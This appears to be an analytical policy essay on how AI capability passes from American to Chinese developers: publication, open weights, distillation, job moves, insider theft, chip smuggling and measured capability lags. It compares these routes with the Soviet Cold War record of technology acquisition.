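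The clearest recent examples of published methods come from China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with two notable inventions. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) reduces the computing needed to train a model by trial and error. Earlier methods used a second model to estimate whether an answer was better than expected. GRPO doesn't need one, because the model writes several answers to the same problem and each is compared with the rest. Each answer gets the value (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *r* is its score, *m* is the group's average score and *s* is the standard deviation. If two answers out of four are right and score 1, and the other two score 0, then *m* and *s* are both 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones get −1.

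DeepSeek's papers are better evidence of independent invention than any official's opinion, because anyone can read them and test the methods. The papers also helped DeepSeek's competitors, since American laboratories read them.

Rivals can also reproduce a method that nobody has published. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, but did not explain how the model was trained. According to Epoch AI, several laboratories produced their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Earlier, a small academic team had come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with little public information. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because others put in the effort once a laboratory has shown that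 something can be done. A company can hardly hide that something is possible, because it has to show what its product can do to sell it.

Nobody appears to have measured how much AI progress depends on published methods and how much on secret ones, but there is some indirect evidence. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't learn everything from papers and rival products. However, the quick imitation of o1 suggests that a secret method may give its owner a lead of only months.

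Secrecy also makes the question harder to study. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Its estimate for o1 is ten times higher, but it calls that figure a "speculative guesstimate".

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model. They get a finished product, though not necessarily the data and methods used to make it. This route is the easiest to document because the developer announces the release.

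OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. The model scored 140.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number. Two days later OpenAI released its best model, GPT-5, which scored 150.0, but did not publish its weights.

In 2026 the most popular open-weight models were Chinese. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of AI systems, were all open-weight and came from the Chinese companies Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. The ranking exaggerates these models' overall popularity, since most customers of Claude, the American company Anthropic's model, don't use OpenRouter. It still shows that Chinese AI capability reaches many users abroad with its owners' consent.

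A developer can't take back a model's weights after releasing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that users can remove an open model's safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them.

Some companies have become less willing to release weights. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that Alibaba, one of China's main open-weight developers, was shifting towards closed releases. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward" in a July 2024 essay, but by 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to withhold the weights of its next model. It then said that it would eventually offer open versions. Baidu, by contrast, opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's success. Companies often reverse these commercial decisions, so the trend towards closure is clearer for training methods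 than for weights.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer puts questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the useful answers. American companies routinely distill their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of service. Distillation is not illegal in itself, so a company that ignores those terms has broken a contract but has not necessarily stolen anything.

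The allegations began in January 2025, after DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival American ones at much lower cost. Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* reported that OpenAI said it knew of Chinese groups trying to replicate American models through distillation and was reviewing whether DeepSeek had done so. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* later described OpenAI's statement as an accusation, which is stronger than what OpenAI said.

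In February 2026 Anthropic published the most detailed allegation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts, which Fox News called fraudulent, for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic could count the accounts and exchanges in its own records, so those numbers are probably sound. Anthropic, not a court, judged who was behind the accounts and what they wanted the answers for.

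The US government then took up the charge in a memo of 23 April. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, WYSU (2026) reported. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described the accused entities as "China-backed", which is a different claim, because a company can be based in China without state backing. The Chinese embassy called the allegation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

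In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3. China's commerce ministry replied that it understood many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, they alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024. They thought this was "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than government direction. The agencies may have had their own intelligence, but only American developers hold full records of the queries, so the advisory is probably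 not independent of those developers' allegations. China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese researchers themselves. For *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train a model from Alibaba's Qwen series. Alibaba's own researchers described using OpenAI models to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. These papers establish that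 Chinese laboratories distil American models, and the researchers had no reason to invent it. They provide much less evidence of the covert collection that American officials allege, since nobody would publish a paper about that.

### How much distillation contributes

The alleged amounts of data are large enough to matter. Epoch AI reports that researchers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude, 25 times as many. Epoch AI concludes, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs severalfold. It says the evidence is patchy and mixes different measures.

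DeepSeek's own experiments show the limits. It used R1 to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Epoch AI compared the models' scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Model sizes are given in active parameters, the weights a model uses for each word it processes.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
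| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, very small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost far more on the other tests. A developer can therefore get one narrow skill cheaply, but a model with the teacher's full range needs to be nearly as large. Epoch AI says distilled models may do better on the tests their developers aimed at than in general use. It also thinks a developer needs to do its own trial-and-error training to build strong reasoning.

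People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor, and that policy should not assume Chinese advances rest only on theft. Her view deserves more weight than either side's because she accepted that the evidence of Chinese distillation was strong and still thought other factors mattered at least as much.

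Withholding a model from the public would protect it from distillation, but its developer would lose the sales. Toner warned that measures to block suspicious use also block legitimate customers. The Shanghai researchers thought that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could become dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

### Staff who change employers

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of secret training methods with them. Toner told the Senate that such secrets frequently pass between companies and between countries this way, but she gave no example. A researcher who moves lawfully and remembers what worked leaves no copied file for an investigator to find, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that few secrets spread through job changes.

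Epoch AI notes that researchers move in both directions. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with much less computing power, while richer companies often poach staff from their rivals. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI suspects that pay is part of the reason most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. If so, American companies may gain more than they lose, though a single person returning with the right knowledge could still matter a lot.

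### Theft by insiders and intruders

Linwei Ding's case is the best-documented theft of AI technology, because a jury heard the evidence and a judge then reviewed the verdict. Ding was a software engineer at Google with access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. Prosecutors alleged that he copied files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, more than 500 according to one account of the case and more than 1,000 according to a later indictment. The files covered Google's own AI chips, a networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one machine. He took information about how to build the computers that train models, not the weights of a model.

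A young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan claimed in a document to have experience with Google's computing platform and proposed to replicate and upgrade it. Ding also applied to a Chinese government-backed programme for attracting technology talent.

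The legal findings changed during 2026:

1. In January a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced that he had acted for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.
2. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out part of the conviction, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He ruled that the evidence could not prove Ding had known or intended, when he took the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. This removed all seven espionage counts.
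3. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison for the trade-secret counts, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.
4. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counted five Chinese entities. By then Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

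The surviving verdict establishes that Ding stole Google's secrets, but not that he did so for the Chinese state. Accounts written between January and August, including Toner's testimony, therefore describe a broader conviction than the one that now stands. The published accounts describe what Ding took and what he promised, but they do not identify any computer that a Chinese company built from the files.

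Outsiders have also broken into AI companies' systems. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American developers. Toner thought much of this data could probably be used to train advanced models. She described both incidents as thefts but did not attribute either to China. They show that the secrets are vulnerable, but not that a rival has them. None of her examples involved stolen weights. The weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes, which makes them hard to remove, but the Mercor theft shows that hackers can take that much data.

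### Chips by purchase, smuggling and rental

The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China. Chinese developers can buy the chips the rules allow, smuggle others, or rent time on machines in other countries.

In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that Hao Global, a Houston-area company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They said Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. Epoch AI expects leading American developers to have data centres with millions of chips each, so 5,000 chips could equip a useful research cluster but could not close the gap alone. Like the traders who supplied the Soviet Union, smugglers who avoid arrest leave no public record, so one prosecution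 shows little about the total smuggled.

Remote rental is harder to trace through customs records because no hardware crosses a border. Epoch AI lists remote rental and smuggling as ways for Chinese laboratories to get more computing power, but does not estimate how much they obtain.

Chinese AI developers have far less computing power than their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI used about 11 times as many calculations to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. This shortage gives Chinese developers a strong reason to distil and to invent more efficient methods. On 16 November 2026 Washington announced further restrictions on chip sales to China, which will probably strengthen both incentives.

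Stealing a chip design would do much less to relieve the shortage. Toner noted that a thief would also need an advanced factory to make the chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC operates most of those.

### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers usually measure a lag by finding when a leading model first reached a follower's score. If an open-weight model scores 150 in June and a closed model first scored 150 in February, the lag is four months. Published figures differ mainly because they cover different models, tests and periods.

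| Date of figure | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open-weight and leading models, general index (Epoch AI) | 3 months on average |
| Data from 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and American models, general index (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, general index (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks only (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
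| October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks only (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software vulnerabilities, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considered the network tests weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. It also thought its set-up slightly underestimated the open models and warned against applying the results to other abilities.

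AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests open models were catching up on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 gap of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI used a different index, so the gap may not have widened again. But AISI had cautioned that its July result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

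Each figure is approximate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind by that measure. But the margin of error on its score runs from 148 to 159. The lower end is below GPT-5's score from August 2025, and the upper end roughly equals the scores of the best closed models of April 2026. The margins for other models also extend further above the score than below it, which suggests that the models share some of the error and that comparisons between them are more reliable than the individual scores.

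### Why a lag doesn't identify the route

A four-month lag has several possible explanations. The follower might have distilled the leader's model, hired one of the leader's researchers, read the same papers or worked out the same idea a little later. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in capability has stayed roughly constant because the gap in computing power has, an explanation that doesn't depend on copying.

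A four-month lag is some evidence against slow imitation, but it is consistent with both parallel invention and distillation. Epoch AI gives three months as an illustrative time for a large training run. A developer that learned of an advance only when a rival released it would then have about one month to understand the idea and prepare. That seems too short to copy a major new method from scratch. It is long enough for a developer that was already working on the same idea, or that could add distilled data late in training, when the runs are shorter.

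Release dates can also understate the gap between laboratories, because a company may hold a finished model for months before selling it. Epoch AI suggests that leading companies could keep their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers. Distillation would then become harder, but the published lag might shrink because the comparison would no longer include the best closed models.

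Changes in the lag are only slightly more informative. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) called the previous two months a breakout period for open models, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Progress like that could come by any of the routes, and a narrowing gap might also mean only that the leader had not produced anything new for a while. Identifying the route would require more specific evidence, such as query records, copied files, shipping papers or a follower's own account of how it trained its model.

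## Does the Soviet evidence carry over to AI?

The Soviet record is a fair guide to what a rival gains from an AI research paper, but a poor one for a finished model. The Corson panel studied published science that stopped well short of a usable product, whereas AI developers publish the science and sometimes the product too.

### The case that it does

The Soviets got their most useful material from restricted documents and Western machines, and only a small part from academic research. Leading American AI developers have largely stopped publishing their best methods, so a rival can't get what matters most from published papers and has to steal it. Tromblay (2025), in a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called insiders the most damaging way China obtains American technology, though he was describing industry in general. Leopold Aschenbrenner,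 a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case for AI in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected secret training methods to matter more within a few years than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger.

The analogy fits best for equipment. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China has some of the world's best AI engineers but cannot make frontier chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it wants. The committee blamed China's weak chipmaking equipment for its weaker chips, its dependence on foreign cloud computing and its lagging models. China remains the largest market for such equipment and buys it legally and illegally. Soviet microelectronics had much the same problem. Engineers in both countries could read Western papers but could not make the hardware.

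Some arithmetic supports the emphasis on equipment. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a Rand Corporation report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods are *m* months out of date needs 2^(*m*/8) times as much computing, which is 1.4 times as much for a four-month lag and 1.8 times as much for a seven-month lag. Offsetting an elevenfold shortage of computing, roughly the estimated difference between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, would take about 28 months of better methods.

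The calculation treats progress as smooth, but reasoning models arrived suddenly and did things that extra computing alone might not have achieved. Still, at the historical rate, secret methods would be worth a tenfold larger cluster, as Aschenbrenner claims, only if their owners stayed more than two years ahead. He expected American developers to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but the measured lags have stayed at months, so either the secrets leaked or rivals did not need them.

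The remaining argument is that secrecy slows the country that imposes it. The National Academy of Sciences' Corson panel contrasted "security through secrecy" with "security by accomplishment", which means keeping a lead by moving faster. It argued that open research exposes errors early, lets people build on the newest ideas and attracts the best students. Its example was the transistor, whose developers shared information about it freely in the early 1950s. The panel credited this with giving the American electronics and computer industries their great lead. Google's publication of the Transformer had a similar effect, since the American companies that now lead AI built on it.

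Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, add a reason for openness that was weaker in 1982: China now works at the front of many sciences, so the United States has more to learn from contact. Writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours diplomacy over military force, they argue that a policy concerned only with security has sharply reduced cooperation and made it harder for Americans to see China's best work. The institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* proposes rules for "smart openness" that build on the science agreement the two governments renewed in December 2024, which requires reciprocity and closer tracking of data. Both works concern science in general, and AI is a harder case because companies do most of the leading research.

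Aschenbrenner rejects the claim that security would slow America too much. He would rather it worked at 90 per cent of its speed and kept an edge than worked at full speed and kept none because rivals stole everything. His comparison assumes that everything leaks without security and nothing leaks with it. If some of the advantage leaks either way, security may not help. Suppose the leader improves by ten units a year and its rival, left alone, by seven. If half of the three-unit advantage leaks, the lead grows by 1.5 units a year. If security slows the leader to nine units and cuts the leakage to a quarter, the advantage falls to two units and the lead still grows by 1.5 units a year. The closer the rival's own pace is to the leader's, the larger the share of the advantage that a small slowdown removes.

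Aschenbrenner's position is also compatible with the Corson panel's. He wanted companies to guard their own secrets, while the panel objected to government limits on university research.

### The case that it does not

A Soviet engineer who read a Western paper still lacked the detailed instructions, the equipment and often the skill to apply what it described. Open weights remove most of these obstacles. Anyone who downloads a model gets an exact copy that works at once, whereas copying an Intel microprocessor took long and careful work.

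The panel's finding does not cover such releases, because a set of weights is neither scientific literature nor contact between researchers. Weights are closer to a ready-to-run factory, the method at the top of Bucy's list. But they come without the instruction that the seller of a factory gave its buyer, so downloading them does not teach anyone how to train the next model.

Published methods are also closer to products than they were. The panel believed people could rarely convey know-how in writing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some valuable AI methods fit into a few sentences or lines of code, although a complete training system may need tens of thousands of lines. They found no strong link between a method's value and the difficulty of stealing it. Participants in their workshop thought the Transformer's central idea was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone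 call. The panel's view therefore still fits the engineering of a large training run but not the ideas behind it.

The next objection is that China can use far more of what it obtains than the Soviet Union could. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) argues that the Soviet economy could not absorb Western technology fast enough to catch up, whereas China has a more dynamic economy, a central place in world supply chains and universities that take part in global research. The United States Studies Centre's *What the Cold War Can Teach Washington About Chinese Tech Tensions* notes that Washington kept working with Moscow on sensitive basic science for parts of the Cold War, but concludes that the new competition is very different.

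This objection is correct about China, but it does not show that open publication now accounts for a larger share of what a rival gains. A rival with good engineers gains more from papers, but it also gains more from stolen documents, distilled data and smuggled chips. It can also invent more for itself, which reduces the harm done by any one leak. Still, "very little" from open science could now be a larger absolute gain than it was for the Soviet Union.

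The Soviet case may be a better model for Russia than for China. KCSI's *If You Can't Beat Them, Steal*, an article on Russian AI strategy, begins with the front companies and recruited sources that the KGB and GRU used to evade Western export controls. Russia's AI industry is much smaller than China's, so stolen methods would probably be harder to use there.

The third objection applies the panel's own reasoning to AI. The panel was willing to restrict research in which the time from basic science to application was short, and the rapid spread of reasoning models showed that AI clearly fits that description. AI also has military uses, and much of the work concerns production techniques. But the panel would not restrict a technology that a rival could get elsewhere, and China now publishes important methods itself. By the panel's standards, most published AI research should therefore stay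 open, though an unpublished method known to one American company might qualify for restriction.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) goes further than the panel. It proposes the Atomic Energy Act, the American law controlling nuclear weapons information, as a precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, including research done outside government. It cites a case in which secrecy seems to have worked. In February 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard withheld a paper showing that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to sustain the chain reaction. German scientists ignored graphite for the rest of the war and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. They had also measured graphite themselves and got a misleading result, so Szilard's silence probably kept them from correcting the mistake rather than causing it.

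That kind of secrecy would be harder to maintain in AI because companies have to show their models to customers, whereas the American government could hide its reactors. AI researchers also work for competing companies in several countries, while Szilard had to persuade only a small group of physicists.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban on some research because better methods raise AI capability even when computing power stays constant. It suggests that governments could begin by limiting publication and funding. The draft agreement is meant to stop everyone, including the United States, from building AI far beyond human ability too soon. Evidence of copying between rivals matters much less to that argument, which would apply even if no rival had ever stolen anything.

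### What the detected cases leave out

Investigators open cases when they suspect that someone has broken a rule. They could trace the files Linwei Ding copied and the chips Alan Hao Hsu shipped, but a Chinese engineer who reads an American paper breaks no rule, so nobody investigates. William Hannas, who ran open-source work on Chinese science for the CIA, told Congress that theft and cyber operations get most of the public's attention while many transfers happen in the open. In *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation* (2023), he called these open transfers "extralegal" because nobody looks closely enough to determine whether they are legal. Hannas and Chang judged in *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019) that the main practices behind AI transfers to China were not illegal, and that many, possibly most, were unknown outside China.

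Differences in detection rates can badly distort a tally of known cases. Suppose there were 20 useful thefts and 100 useful borrowings from open work, and investigators detected a quarter of the thefts and one in a hundred of the borrowings. They would record five thefts and one borrowing. Theft would make up 83 per cent of known cases but only 17 per cent of all cases. Tromblay's ranking of insiders as the most damaging route may be right, but a list of prosecutions could not establish it.

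The bias does not run entirely one way. Some borrowing is easier to see in AI than it was in Soviet design bureaux, because AI researchers often name the open model they started from, as DeepSeek and the Shanghai team did with Qwen. These statements show that the researchers used the open model, but not how far they would have got without it. Skilled thieves, however, may leave no trace. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China had penetrated every American AI laboratory and was downloading its research every night. Andreessen offered no evidence, but a lack of detected thefts would not prove him wrong.

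Expert opinion also does not show how often attackers use each method or how much they gain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists how feasible various attacks on AI secrets would be. The specialists thought that human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures offered good opportunities to every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states.

Soviet shares changed with the unit of measurement, and AI shares would too:

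| What someone counts | What dominates the total | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Distillation, with 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's allegation alone | One sentence about a training method may be worth more than millions of answers |
| Value | Possibly a few methods, or one set of weights | Nobody has agreed on a way to price them |
| Collectors | State bodies, if they gather most of the material | Much of what they gather may be public |
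| Broken rules | Theft and smuggling | Papers, open weights and lawful job moves |

Hannas says that China employs more than 100,000 people to collect and analyse open scientific material, about as many as the Corson subpanel estimated for the Soviet Union. Counting material by who collected it would credit the Chinese state with everything these people read, just as the KGB got credit for ordering public reports.

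The line between legal and illegal transfers is equally unstable. Hannas lists breach of contract and reverse engineering as illegal, so distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service would count as illegal too. But American trade-secret law generally lets people reverse-engineer a product they obtained lawfully. Since the alleged distillation involves millions of exchanges, reclassifying it as legal could change the overall result from "mostly illegal" to "mostly legal".

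### A published method and a stolen model

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish stolen weights, which a thief can use immediately, from a training method, which can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. A rival that had learned this technique before publication would have had no new model to run, but it could have made each of its later models much more useful if it had the computing power, data and engineers to train them.

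How much this matters depends on chips. In an illustrative case, one rival reads a paper describing a method that halves the computing needed for training, and another steals a leading model's weights, which take up two terabytes. Both use Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Storing the weights takes 25 chips, and four eight-chip servers, with 32 chips in total, leave some memory for running the model. At the $30,000 a chip assumed earlier for the smuggling case, the 32 chips would cost about $1 million.

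Suppose a reader of the paper wants to train a model like DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, training on 32 chips would take about ten years.

| Chips available | Rival with the published method | Rival with the stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | Understands the method but cannot use it | Has a file it cannot run |
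| 32 | Trains the model in five years instead of ten | Runs the stolen model at once, for a limited number of users |
| 5,000 | Trains the model in 12 days instead of 23 | Runs it for many users, adapts it and uses its answers to train other models |

A rival without chips could still sell the method or the weights to someone who has chips, or rent a computer abroad. For a rival with 32 chips, stealing the weights is far more valuable than reading the method, because it skips training that the rival could never have done. With 5,000 chips, stealing the weights still brings more at first, but the advantage starts to shrink, because the stolen model falls behind as the leader releases better ones. A rival that has read the method can use it in every later training run until something better replaces it.

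The calculation leaves out failed experiments, which use a lot of computing, and the data and skill that training requires. All of these make the paper worth less to a weak rival. The calculation also treats the two acquisitions as separate, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

Suppose the leader has 11 times as much computing as its rival and secretly uses a method that doubles its effective computing. Its effective advantage is then 22 times, and publishing the method would bring it back to 11. Unlike theft, publication would also help other companies, including the leader's allies, and some might publish improvements that the leader could use.

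If the developer had released the weights openly, the rival would have obtained the same two terabytes legally, and the right-hand column would not change. In the Soviet record, espionage ranks above open sources in value per item because Western governments and firms kept their most useful items closed. With AI models, the developer decides whether a model is open or closed.

The difference between stealing weights and stealing methods could also shrink. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would do little for China. He was much more worried about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to invent methods and build its successors. The thief would still need chips to run the experiments.

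### What would settle the comparison

To decide whether closing a route is worthwhile, a government needs to know how much it would delay a rival in getting the capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this delay. Each route, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release, delivers a good enough substitute at some rate, and the rates add up. If they total *λ* a year, the average wait is 1/*λ* years, and closing a route with rate *r* lengthens it by 1/(*λ* − *r*) − 1/*λ* years.

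In Commey's baseline, a sophisticated adversary has a total acquisition rate of 0.95 a year, so it waits about 1.05 years on average. If foreign releases supplied 0.25 of that 0.95, an invented figure, they would account for 26 per cent of first acquisitions. Ending them would lengthen the average wait to 1.43 years, a delay of four and a half months. If foreign releases were the adversary's only route, ending them would prevent acquisition entirely. We therefore cannot tell from a route's share of acquisitions what closing it would achieve, even with perfect Soviet statistics.

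Commey also models ordinary defenders, such as people who maintain widely used software, and assumes that they find substitutes at a rate of 0.70 a year. After a year without a public release, 61 per cent of sophisticated adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would have found one. Withholding the AI model would therefore hold back a somewhat larger share of defenders than of sophisticated adversaries. It would also hold back nearly all the opportunists, who lack the means to find a substitute, and this is a strong argument for withholding. Commey chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them, and each of the four release policies he compared came out best under some assumptions.

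Real rates would have to come from a sample of important advances. For each one, researchers would need to know when the leader had it, when it became public or leaked, when a rival first used it, how the rival learned of it, and how much it helped. How much an advance helped is easier to measure in AI than it was for Soviet weapons, because a laboratory can train the same model with and without a method and compare the results. The rest is much harder to find out. The National Academy of Sciences report warned in 1982 that this kind of tracing would be difficult even within one country, where researchers could interview everyone involved.

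There is no public record of AI technology acquisition like the VPK's. Chinese AI developers compete with one another, and there is no public evidence of a central body that takes their requests and logs the results, as the VPK did for Soviet ministries. Engineers can also download papers and models without filing a request. The relevant records are scattered among American companies' query logs, chip dealers' accounts, intelligence files and Chinese developers' notes on their experiments. Most of their owners have commercial or security reasons to keep them private.

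China may have a partial record of the foreign technology it has acquired. Hannas counted more than 900 technology transfer centres there, which presumably keep files. But if those files resemble the VPK's, they would not show how collectors obtained each item or what engineers learned from their reading.

Hannas asked Congress for a national centre that would use unclassified sources to track foreign transfers of science and technology. It could monitor joint research, recruitment programmes, investments and published work, which criminal investigators tend to miss. However, it would need records from companies and intelligence agencies to find distillation queries and undetected thefts, and so to compare openness with espionage.
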